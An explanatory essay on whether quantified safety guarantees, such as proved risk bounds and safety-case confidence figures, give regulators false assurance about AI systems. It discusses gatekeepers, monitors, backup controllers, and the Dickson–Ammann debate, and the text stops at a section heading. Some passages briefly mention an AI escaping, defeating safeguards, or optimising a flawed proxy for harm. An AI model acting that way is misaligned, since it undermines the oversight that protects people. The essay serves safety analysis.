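# False assurance from quantified safety guarantees in AI governance

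## What a number attached to a proven safety property says

A quantified safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property, together with a number, usually an upper limit on the probability that the system violates that property. Some AI researchers want the most capable AI systems to have such guarantees before anyone uses them where a failure could kill people. Others doubt that the guarantees are achievable, or worry that they would mislead the people who rely on them.

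False assurance is confidence in a system's safety that goes beyond what the evidence supports because of how the evidence is presented. A regulator can be falsely assured even if the system is in fact safe, because the term describes how well the regulator's belief fits the evidence. Even honest reporting can cause it. A company may report a correct proof, and a minister may still conclude that an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, when the proof establishes something much narrower. Words such as "very low risk" can have the same effect. No publicly known approval of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems) rests on a proven bound on its overall risk to the world, so most of the evidence about how people handle such numbers comes from other fields.

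### Specification, world model and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the best-known version of the proposal, describes a guarantee with three components. The specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The world model is a mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings and how the system's outputs change them. The verifier is a procedure that uses the world model to check the system against the specification and issues a certificate that others can check.

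One of their examples is an AI system that decides which requests a made-to-order DNA service accepts. The specification requires it to refuse sequences that someone could use to produce a pathogen or toxin. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The verifier must then show that, for a given sequence, the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound.

A safety proof needs a world model because harm happens outside the computer. Without one, a proof can only cover the relation between a system's inputs and outputs. It can show, for instance, that a small change to an image never changes the label a classifier gives it, which is useful to know but doesn't establish whether anyone will be hurt.

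In the formal version of the definition, the specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m), where π is the AI system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and m is the world model. The verifier computes or estimates that value. Because the real world is not an input, the value applies only to that pair, and someone has to argue separately that m resembles the environment where the system will run.

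The specification needs its own justification. Dalrymple and colleagues ask how one would formalise the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, and they concede that "harm" is vague, with disputed edge cases. A designer can substitute something easier to define, but the substitute may no longer match real harm once a capable system optimises for it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would give, with world models rated from level 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7, and verifiers from 0 to 10. A level 1 world model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can read, while a level 3 model has been fully audited by human experts. Because the scales are separate, two companies with equally strong verifiers could each publish a bound of one in a million, one relative to the unreadable simulator and the other relative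 to the audited model. Dalrymple and colleagues would refuse to call the weakest combinations guarantees, but a reader who sees only the figure cannot tell a weak combination from a strong one.

### How a proof comes to carry a number

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system always meets its specification, for every input, so that the probability of a violation within the model is zero. Control engineers have long produced such proofs with certificates, which are functions whose existence is enough to prove the property. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the classic case, the Lyapunov function. An engineer assigns every state of a machine a quantity resembling stored energy, lowest at the intended resting point, and shows that this quantity falls along every path the machine can take near that point. The machine must then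 settle there, so the engineer doesn't need to simulate each path.

When the model includes chance, a proof usually cannot show that the probability of a violation is zero. Instead, it gives a sound upper bound on that probability within the model. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) proves such bounds for neural network controllers. In the best cases, the controller has at least a 99.9999% probability of reaching its target without first entering an unsafe state, so its probability of failure is at most one in a million.

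The method is easier to follow than its title. Write ρ for the success probability to be proved. A function V gives every state a positive score, and V has to meet these conditions:

- V is at most 1 in every state where the system may start.
- V is at least 1/(1−ρ) in every unsafe state. For ρ = 99.9999% that threshold is one million.
- V falls on average at every step, until the system reaches its target or the score reaches the threshold.

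A run that ends in an unsafe state must therefore climb from a score of 1 or less to a million. If more than one run in a million did so, those runs alone would lift the average score above 1. This is impossible because the score starts at 1 or lower and falls on average, so at most one run in a million can end in an unsafe state.

In practice, a second neural network learns the function, and a program checks the conditions on a grid of points, using limits on how fast the functions can change to cover the gaps between points. This check takes a great deal of computation when the score climbs to a million, so Badings and colleagues work with the logarithm, which lowers the threshold to about 14.

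The proof involves no approximation or sampling. But it assumes a known rule for how the state changes and a known probability distribution for the noise. If a drone meets gusts that the distribution leaves out, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to that drone.

The weakest form is for cases where nobody can find a proof certificate or write down a formal definition of harm. The verifier estimates an upper bound, and the estimate converges on a valid bound as computation increases. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain the idea with a committee. Each member holds a different theory of the world, all the theories fit the data equally well, and one unknown member is right. The most pessimistic member's estimate of the danger is a valid upper bound because the right member's estimate is never higher, whereas a majority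 vote could miss a danger that only the right member foresees.

Theories differ in plausibility, so their method weights each one by how plausible it is given the data. It multiplies that weight by the theory's predicted probability of harm, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm prediction as the bound. For independent observations, they prove that the true probability of harm is no higher than this figure after enough data. This requires the true theory to be among the candidates. The bounds also hold only with some probability, and demanding more certainty generally makes them looser. The theorem for independent data establishes that a sufficient number of observations exists without giving that number, so users cannot tell from it whether they have enough data yet for the estimate to be a bound.

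### Numbers that look alike

A limit proved inside a model is a conditional bound, which limits the probability of harm only if the specification, the world model and the proof are all correct. Safety documents contain at least two other kinds of figure that can look identical to it.

One kind of number is a failure rate estimated from tests. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and so probably fails less than once per million miles in the same conditions. Even "probably" overstates the evidence, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time. Reaching the usual 95% confidence takes roughly three million miles without a failure. The calculation uses no world model, but it relies on the assumption that future conditions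 will resemble the test. That assumption could fail if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. It is even less reliable for language models, since testers try a finite set of prompts and users will try others.

The other is a confidence figure, an assessor's probability that the main claim of a safety case is true. It measures the assessor's belief, not how often something happens. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, for why a system is safe enough for a particular use. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses much the same definition. The evidence may include proofs and test results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to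 the British nuclear industry in 1965. It also describes a failure known as "paper safety", in which the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision.

Suppose the DNA company publishes all three numbers. It has proved that the chance of accepting a dangerous order is at most one in a million. In trials, its system missed one dangerous sequence in 10,000. An outside assessor is 99% confident that the safety case holds. Then biologists discover a new way for a sequence to cause disease, which the world model leaves out. The theorem is still correct about the old model, and the trial result is still an accurate record of the sequences tested. Only the assessor's 99% needs to change, and it will change only if the assessor hears of the discovery and revises it.

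### One in a million with a 1% doubt

What a regulator would like to know is the overall risk, the probability of harm once the chance that the assumptions are wrong is included. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to relate it to the published figure. They were writing about catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and accidents in particle physics, but the algebra is general. Let X be the harm and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

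P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

A proof supplies a limit on the first factor only. Call that limit p, and write d for the probability that the specification, the model or the proof is wrong. If nobody can rule out harm in that case, the only safe value for P(X | not A) is 1, and the formula becomes

overall risk ≤ p(1−d) + d.

If a proof bounds the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the specification or the model is wrong, the overall risk is at most 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01, or 0.01000099. That is about 1%, which is 10,000 times the proved bound. Improving the proved bound a thousandfold, to one in a billion, would lower the limit on overall risk by only about one part in ten thousand, while halving the chance that the specification or the model is wrong would cut it nearly in half.

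The 1% is an upper bound, not a forecast, because a wrong model does not make a disaster certain. Anyone with grounds for thinking that harm is unlikely even when the model is wrong can replace the assumed probability of 1 with a smaller one. If that probability is one in a thousand, the overall risk in the example is about 11 in a million, only 11 times the headline figure. Ord and colleagues give a similar example in which a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the chance of a flaw in its argument is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. But the probability of harm when the model is wrong has to come from outside the proof, because the proof covers only cases where its assumptions hold.

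Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed argument can overstate an ordinary probability as easily as understate it. But when an estimate is already extremely low, almost any correction will raise it. They say a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, though nothing removes it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, and concludes that the upper bound on its total risk mostly reflects the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. It adds that a flawed assessment would not make the collider dangerous.

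People who propose guarantees for AI know that these depend on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to represent its own uncertainty, and a footnote in their paper describes a simple case in which the model has at most a small probability of being wrong at each step, so the real-world guarantee weakens with every step. If that probability is at most one in ten thousand, a property proved with certainty in the model holds in reality with a probability of at least about 99% over 100 steps and 90% over 1,000. The danger of false assurance begins when a press release or ministerial briefing repeats the figure without the footnote.

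### Where the idea stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, runs a £59m programme devoted to the idea, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let an autonomous agent act only within agreed specifications. Before letting the agent act, the gatekeeper would have to prove, for example, an upper bound on the probability of significantly unsafe consequences. Teams of people would audit the mathematical models that the proofs depended on.

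In November 2025 the programme cancelled an £18m award for developing specialised machine learning and put the money into a general toolkit for modelling and proof. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. In May 2026 Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple as programme director, set out a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. It treats timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before and starts with cybersecurity.

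The narrower target makes the assumptions easier to defend. A firewall's ability to block forbidden messages depends on code and hardware, whereas whether an AI agent ever harms anyone depends on nearly everything. But as AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann writes in the new thesis, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to understand and audit carefully. In the formula, AI is making p easier to establish but leaving most of d unchanged. ARIA has since put £22m into eight cybersecurity projects. In the open call on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, it asks for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate red team will try to break into each system after its builders have verified it.

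## The case that such numbers mislead and the case that safety claims need them

Few critics of quantified guarantees object to mathematical proof. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) expresses a liking for formal verification (the use of mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property). Hatfield-Dodds also maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users. Supporters of quantified guarantees accept that a proof holds only relative to a model. The two sides disagree about what happens when the proof and its number reach people who did not produce them.

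The critics make three independent arguments. Readers could misunderstand an honest figure, developers could game a figure that readers understand, and a figure could rest on guesswork even if nobody misreads or games it.

### Readers keep the figure and lose the conditions

The conditions of a proved bound take many pages to state and expertise to judge, but the figure fits in a headline. Ministers, journalists and busy officials will therefore remember the figure and treat it as the overall risk. Both sides accept everything in this argument except the prediction about readers.

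Andrew Dickson argues the point about conditions in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, the essay that Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) quotes and answers. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the physical landing or a short circuit in the computer running the software. By one breakdown that Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would still leave about four-fifths of that risk.

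Hatfield-Dodds describes four levels at which engineers can describe a system: the properties that should always hold, the specification of what the system does, the program that does it, and the physical world. Formal methods struggle with the gap between each level and the next. Adding a world model doesn't close the last gap, because the developer still has to persuade everyone that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds says of this approach that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather the developer spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and explaining why each item would or wouldn't be a problem.

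Moving a problem can be worthwhile if that makes it easier to solve, and experts can at least examine a written model part by part. But a finished proof can give false assurance because it makes the work look complete.

Short descriptions of safety guarantees can leave out a lot. "Provably safe DNA synthesiser", for example, can describe either a stronger or a weaker guarantee for a machine that makes DNA to order. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed that such machines carry proofs of safety. Hatfield-Dodds, a specialist, took this as the stronger demand, to prove every sequence harmless to humans, and estimated that it would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered in a comment under Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes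 nothing else. That is far more achievable, but it leaves the board to judge whether the listed sequences are harmless.

Familiar terms can mislead in a similar way. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to how AI companies have borrowed terms from safety engineering. In that field, a safety case has to show that a system meets a target already derived from an accepted level of risk. They complain that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the safety case to set the target. They also criticise companies' claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", because the companies neither define a catastrophe nor give a threshold. Defence officials who know the terms from their older use may then approve a system with only "a veneer of safety".

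Khlaaf and Myers West want more numbers, not fewer. They describe a process in which an official recognises a kind of evidence that deserved trust elsewhere and extends that trust to a system that has not earned it. But this could happen at least as easily with the terms "proof" and "guarantee" as with "safety case".

One remedy is to forbid relying on a single score alone. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone who deploys AI in a sensitive field such as medicine or credit should answer yes or no to six questions. Does real use fall within the authorised domain? Can someone check the outputs? Does anyone monitor the system after release? Is a named party responsible? Can the people affected appeal? Is there a procedure for withdrawing the system? The lowest answer decides. A system that lacked only an appeal procedure would average 5/6, or 83%, which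 looks respectable, but it would not be approved because its lowest score is 0. The paper permits a summary score for convenience as long as it never replaces the six answers.

### Developers work on whatever decides approval

Suppose a regulator approves any system whose proved upper bound on risk is below a set limit. The developer writes, or at least pays for, the specification, the world model and the proof, and loses money each month approval is delayed. Making the system safer would lower the bound, but so might leaving an awkward hazard out of the model. If leaving it out is cheaper, the bound will fall faster than the actual risk.

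Under the formula for overall risk, the proved bound can be far lower than the limit on overall risk. If the proved bound is one in 100,000, but there is a 1% chance that the specification or the model is wrong and no way to rule out harm in that case, the limit on overall risk is about 1%. If the developer then drops a poorly understood hazard from the model, the proved bound might fall to one in a million while the chance of such an error rises to 2%. The limit on overall risk would then double, even though the proved bound is ten times lower.

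Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law in acknowledging a version of this problem, where a capable AI system optimises for a flawed proxy for harm. In the critics' argument, the company is an optimiser too. Bridges and Woolcock, in a World Bank publication on public administration, identify the same danger in relying too heavily on figures, since reaching an easily measured target can become a false standard of wider success. They also warn that political pressure can lead people to manipulate important indicators.

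A regulator could respond with stricter rules about what a model must include, but companies would then look for ways around those rules. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996), which restates the thesis of Porter's book *Trust in Numbers*, describes this pattern in taxation. Authorities publish detailed rules, accountants find loopholes and stretch them, and the authorities publish more rules. Porter doesn't think it would work better to trust citizens to pay a fair share, or to let experts decide what each person owes. Taxpayers would soon suspect those experts of abusing their power. By the same reasoning, a regulator could know that companies game a safety figure and still prefer it to their word.

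### Guesses with decimal places

A calculation cannot be more reliable than its inputs, and for advanced AI some of those inputs are judgements. Nobody can calculate from a world model the chance that it omits the hazard that matters. One assessor may put that chance at 1% and another, with the same documents, at 3%. If the proved bound is one in a million, adding it to their estimates gives limits on overall risk of 1.0001% and 3.0001%. A reader who sees only the total cannot tell that 0.0001% comes from a theorem and the rest is a guess.

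Porter explains why officials may want such figures anyway. He argues that organisations bind themselves to numerical rules mostly when outsiders distrust them and no longer accept their judgement. Secure elites can rely on discretion, but weak or exposed bodies need a procedure that appears to give the same answer whoever follows it.

The main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. For years the congressmen who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts and asked few hard questions about its calculations. A 1936 law then required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs. Electricity companies and railways, which saw the projects as government competition, sent representatives to hearings to attack the Corps's freight forecasts and interest-rate assumptions.

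The Corps had even more trouble with a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation. Both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice depend on whether the dam would do more for flood control, which was the Corps's business, or for irrigation, which was the Bureau's. The agencies calculated benefits differently and got contradictory results. They fought in public for more than a decade. To avoid another such dispute, the government moved towards uniform methods and increasingly recruited academic economists to apply them.

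The agencies needed a method they would all accept, and they could agree on one without getting better at measuring the benefits of a dam. A new AI regulator would face similar pressure from both rich companies and a worried public, and might want a number whether or not anyone could calculate a good one.

But the history also supports the case for numbers. Because the Corps had to produce a ratio of benefits to costs, its opponents had something definite to attack. They won few of these disputes, Porter writes, but they made it very difficult for the Corps to defend its discretion. Supporters of quantified guarantees want AI developers to face that kind of questioning.

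### Setting a limit and holding a system to it

Supporters of quantified guarantees start from the political premise that society, not engineers, should decide how much risk to accept from useful technologies. That decision constrains a developer only if a regulator can tell whether a particular system complies. A standard such as "acceptably safe" leaves whoever applies it to decide how much risk is acceptable. Supporters therefore argue that the standard must set a numerical limit, and that the developer's evidence must produce a number the regulator can compare with it.

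Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could decide how many harmful events of each size to tolerate per year. Engineers call this a societal risk curve, and it might permit a ten-death accident once in a thousand years and a thousand-death accident once in a million years. They want these limits to be set through collective deliberation and then written into the formal specification.

Supporters of quantified safety claims also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for published figures, since engineers could have learned why bridges collapse without publishing probabilities.

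Khlaaf and Myers West, whose complaint about borrowed vocabulary helps the critics, agree with the supporters that safety claims need numbers. They think the AI debate has skipped the question "How safe is safe enough?", and they take their answer from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that when AI companies both estimate the risk and decide what is tolerable, they take over a decision that belongs to democratic institutions.

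Engineers already check systems against limits in this way. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a scale of safety integrity levels, which grades a safety system by how often it fails when called on. Level 2 allows between one failure in 100 demands and one in 1,000, and level 3 between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. A plant that requires level 3 must therefore reject an emergency shutdown system that fails once in 500 demands, because it reaches only level 2. Engineers could not make that decision from the phrase "highly reliable", which could describe either level.

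A safety claim can sometimes be compared with a limit without using numbers. If a law banned DNA synthesisers from making unlisted sequences outright, a proof that a synthesiser never makes one would satisfy the law without any probability. Numbers become hard to avoid once the law tolerates some risk, because somebody then has to establish that the risk is low enough.

A more serious difficulty is that the limit and the bound may measure different things. Starr's limit concerns actual deaths, whether or not an engineer foresaw the accident, while a conditional bound leaves out accidents that nobody modelled. A regulator who allows a risk of one in 100,000 and approves a system because its proved bound is one in a million makes the mistake the critics predict. The limit should be compared with overall risk, and any estimate of overall risk includes a guess about what the model leaves out.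 The supporters' argument therefore justifies asking for a number, but it does not show that a proof alone can supply the right one.

### Assumptions that others can inspect

Ammann also defends guarantees because they bring assumptions into the open. Every plan for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be false. A company that relies on tests may never write those beliefs down, whereas a guarantee requires the developer to state them where other people can dispute them.

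Dalrymple and colleagues write that probabilistic safety assessment in other dangerous industries requires the developer to set out every premise needed to conclude that the system meets the required level of risk. The regulator and the public can then reject a premise. Ammann contrasts this with training a chatbot on a written "constitution". Anyone can read it, but it isn't clear how its sentences shape what the chatbot does.

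Supporters also claim that people who do not trust the developer can check the result. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a program of a few hundred lines can verify it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, which states could ratify partly because each could verify that the others were not diverting nuclear activities to military use. Ammann thinks test results serve this purpose less well, because a company would have to share a lot of sensitive information before a rival had reason to believe them.

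Dickson asks how the buyer of a DNA synthesiser would know that the machine they received is the one the proof describes. The wiring might differ, or someone might have built in a secret way around the controls. A person who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. Ammann replies that cryptographic methods can tie a proof to a particular system, but accepts that users must then be able to trust the hardware. That shifts some of the trust from the developer to the chip maker. This may be an improvement, especially if several governments can inspect the chips, but it does not provide a proof that anyone can check without trusting someone else.

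The audit's larger limitation is that formal checks, as Konrad and colleagues put it, are decisive only within their specified formal system. A computer can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but to find out whether the premises are true, the regulator needs biologists, network engineers or other experts in what the model describes. Stating the assumptions openly protects only people who read them or rely on someone who does.

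### Do the advocates promise zero risk?

Ammann quotes Dickson's charge that advocates of guarantees mostly want proofs that "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI systems in the physical world. Dickson thinks it would be much more reasonable to use formal models to roughly estimate failure rates. Ammann calls this a false choice, because a proof can also establish a limit above zero, such as a 1% chance that a component overheats.

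Ammann is right about the text of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, which allows for such limits. But Dickson did not invent the absolute version. In an earlier paper, Tegmark and Omohundro, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that anyone who wants to be sure an AI never escapes or invents a bioweapon must run only versions that provably obey those requirements. That paper hardly mentioned probability, so a reader who came to the idea through it would reasonably have expected certainty.

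Dickson later gave a better reason for focusing on zero risk. Advocates want guarantees partly because people, or other AI systems, will try to defeat the safeguards. A guarantee that a machine has only a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen is then of little use, because the attacker will try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 63%.

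Ammann's side could reply that a bound can be much smaller than 1%, and that its users can add up the risk across attempts. If a proof limits the chance of failure to one in a million per order, whatever the customer asks for, then 10,000 orders a year carry a risk of at most 1% a year within the model. This helps only if the world model includes the attacker's options and whoever publishes the bound says whether it applies per order, per machine or per year. A figure of one in a million is close to meaningless without that unit, and readers might lose track of it.

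The field's name adds to the false assurance. In a comment under Ammann's post, a researcher who works on these methods describes them as layers of "swiss cheese", because each has holes and safety comes from stacking several. If so, the researcher adds, "guaranteed safe" is a misnomer.

### Does a cautious model answer the objection that a model is not the world?

Dickson's central objection is that proofs about AI will concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Predicting what a new virus does to people, Dickson argues, would require simulating the virus and a whole human body in detail, starting from detailed measurements of that body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

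Ammann answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact value. If that prediction is true, a proof can use it, and nobody has to measure everything first. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps for many things that could not.

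For the virus, this approach replaces the simulated body with a much smaller calculation. A scientist would model whether any protein the virus codes for could interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus into the cell. If no pair can, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, since these need to enter cells too. Ammann accepts such false alarms in exchange for a model that errs on the safe side.

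This answers the demand for complete simulation and complete data, since checking whether a bridge will hold a lorry doesn't require predicting the position of every atom in the bridge. But it doesn't show how anyone would know that the model errs on the safe side. The virus test is sound only if the list of human surface proteins is complete, the calculation never misses an interaction, and a virus has no other way into a cell. These are claims about biology that no proof inside the model can establish, and a modeller who is cautious about every listed uncertainty may still have left one out. Passing the test also wouldn't establish that a sequence is safe, because one that codes for a toxin might pass and still be lethal.

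A model can be useful without a proven margin of error, but a guarantee needs one. One of Ammann's own examples shows the difference. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but Ammann notes that nobody has certified how large its errors can be.

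A model can also be too cautious to be useful. If it allows for every conceivable danger, it will rule out nearly every action, and the safest controller will be one that never acts. A reply under Ammann's post, apparently by Hatfield-Dodds, calls it "risible" to claim that developers can build models that are both sound and permissive enough to be useful. Another participant answered that the proposal was less than a year old and that funded projects were under way to test it. To settle the question, somebody has to build such a model for a system that matters and let others attack it.

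Ammann also proposes a monitor that would compare what happens with what the model predicted, and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two diverged. The critic approves of monitoring but thinks it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". With a bound that depends on the model being right, monitoring is useful because it checks whether the model is right. In the formula for overall risk, monitoring reduces the probability of harm when the model is wrong, which the proof cannot do. The objection is fair against the everyday sense of "guarantee", which most of the public would have in mind.

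The backup also bears on Dickson's complaint that guarantees will hold only for short periods. In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier looks a couple of steps ahead and checks whether the backup could still return the system to safety. If not, the backup takes over at once. The verifier therefore doesn't have to prove that the advanced AI controller will stay safe indefinitely. This could work well for a power grid or a vehicle, which has safer states to return to. It would do little for an AI system that publishes the recipe for a toxin, since nobody can take the recipe back.

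### Where they talk past each other

Much of the exchange between Dickson and Ammann concerns two compatible claims. Dickson argues that formal verification is unlikely to give strong protection against the worst AI threats in the near term. Ammann argues that the research deserves serious investment, while acknowledging that it may fail. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety, and thinks it suits electrical grids and supply chains better. Dickson also doesn't expect any chatbot to come with a proof that it will never misinform anyone.

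The critic who commented on Ammann's post makes a sharper version of this complaint, saying that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether guarantees are feasible, but about the most powerful AI systems when they discuss why guarantees matter. The critic concedes that the two arguments often come from different advocates. A politician who hears both may still think that the proofs available for power grids also cover a general-purpose AI system.

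Dickson and Ammann also disagreed about how soon AI would help. Dickson expected it to speed up the proving but not the harder work of modelling and specification. Ammann hoped for AI assistants that would suggest parts of a model and produce counterexamples, while people made the final decisions. Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA warns that trust now concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which is somewhat closer to Dickson's view of where the difficulty lies.

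Neither Dickson nor Ammann examines how a regulator would read the number. Dickson mainly argues that nobody will obtain the strong proofs, while Ammann argues that the proofs would come with their assumptions attached. Whether a reader weighs those assumptions depends on how people behave, so it can't be settled by logic.

### What the two sides would have to show

Four disagreements are about facts:

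- Do people trust a safety claim too much because it contains a number or a proof? The critics predict that they do, even with the conditions printed alongside. The supporters need regulators, or the auditors on whom regulators rely, to notice a bad assumption when a developer states it.
- When approval depends on a figure, do developers improve the figure without improving safety? Some gaming is almost certain. What matters is how much of it goes on, and whether outside checks can keep it small enough for the figure to remain useful.
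- How have proofs and safety figures held up when people relied on them? A record of failures caused mostly by faulty models and specifications would support the critics' view that a low proved bound reveals little about overall risk. If systems with proofs have nonetheless failed much less often than similar systems without them, the supporters have a good reply.
- What do words conceal? If two assessors both write "very low risk" and one means one in a hundred while the other means one in a million, a verbal rating has hidden a disagreement that numbers would have exposed. If assessors mean roughly the same thing by their words, dropping the numbers costs much less.

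## Calculating confidence in a safety argument

Any estimate of overall risk includes a guess about whether the safety argument is sound. Since the 1990s, safety engineers have tried to replace that guess with a calculation. They assign a probability to each part of a written safety argument and combine these into one confidence figure for the whole. If this method worked, the objection that such figures are guesses stated with unjustified precision would be much weaker.

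Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of SRI International, think such figures can be useful, but only after reviewers have found the argument logically sound and have tried hard to refute it. They set out their method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020).

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer, where possible, to put a probability inside the claim itself, as in "this controller fails at most once in a million runs", so that engineers can argue for the probability directly. Someone still has to judge how far to believe the claim, and the confidence figure records that judgement.

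### Review first, numbers last

An Assurance 2.0 safety case is structured as a tree. The main claim, at the top, might be that releasing an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Narrower subclaims support it, and evidence supports those. A step may also have a sideclaim, which states a condition the step depends on. For example, a test result supports a claim about real use only if the test resembled real use. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to write these conditions down separately because much of the remaining doubt tends to be about them.

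Reviewers first check that each claim follows from the claims beneath it. Then they look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step if they proved correct. A defeater may be a reason to think that a claim is false, that the evidence for it is poor, or that the evidence is sound but doesn't support the claim. For example, suppose a company has successfully rehearsed an emergency shutdown of its AI system, but its managers have a record of ignoring the procedure when a shutdown would cost money. That record makes the rehearsal a poor guide to a real emergency. Until someone resolves a defeater, reviewers treat the claim it challenges, and every claim above that one, as unsupported.

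*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox et al., 2025) applies the method to AI and explains why outsiders should do part of this search. A developer's own team wants to show that its system is safe and will tend to read the evidence that way, so it needs opponents whose job is to find flaws. The paper cites a missile defence system in which an external review found a risk of inadvertent launch.

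Some doubts remain, and the reviewers must decide whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept. They might accept ten minor warnings from a code-checking tool but not a hundred. Barrett and colleagues got stuck at this stage. Their safety case relies on monitoring to catch unforeseen kinds of cyberattack. If any doubt remains about the monitoring, the reviewers must estimate how much harm an undetected attack could do, which they can hardly do for an attack they cannot describe.

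Reviewers also weigh the evidence, because high confidence in a claim may depend little on the evidence offered for it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example about software testing, with invented figures. Their inputs imply 98.5% confidence that the software is correct before anyone tests it, and confidence rises to 99.5% when it passes its tests. Nearly all of that confidence was there before the tests, which incorrect software would also pass about a third of the time.

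Barrett and others later weighed the evidence in a Google DeepMind argument that an AI system lacks certain dangerous abilities. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the test tasks only weakly confirmed the stronger claims, such as that the system lacks the stealth of a top human.

### Multiplying confidences and adding doubts

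At the time of Barrett and colleagues' 2025 study, Assurance 2.0 offered two rules for combining probabilities. Both assume that if all the supporting parts are true, the claim is true, so confidence in the claim should be at least the probability that all the parts are true.

For two parts, A and B, that probability is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

If A and B are independent, learning that A is true doesn't change the probability of B, so P(B | A) is simply P(B). Extending this to n independent parts with confidences c₁ to cₙ gives the product rule:

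confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

The sum-of-doubts rule does without independence. The doubt about a part is 1 minus the confidence in it, written d. The probability that at least one part is false can never exceed the sum of the separate doubts, so

confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ),

or zero if the doubts add up to more than 1. Barrett and colleagues say that this rule also assumes independence, but the inequality holds however the parts relate to one another.

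If the three parts of a safety argument have confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, the product rule gives an overall confidence of 61.2%. The doubts are 10%, 15% and 20%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives at least 55%. The two results get closer as the doubts shrink.

### A cyber-misuse argument that scores 17% or zero

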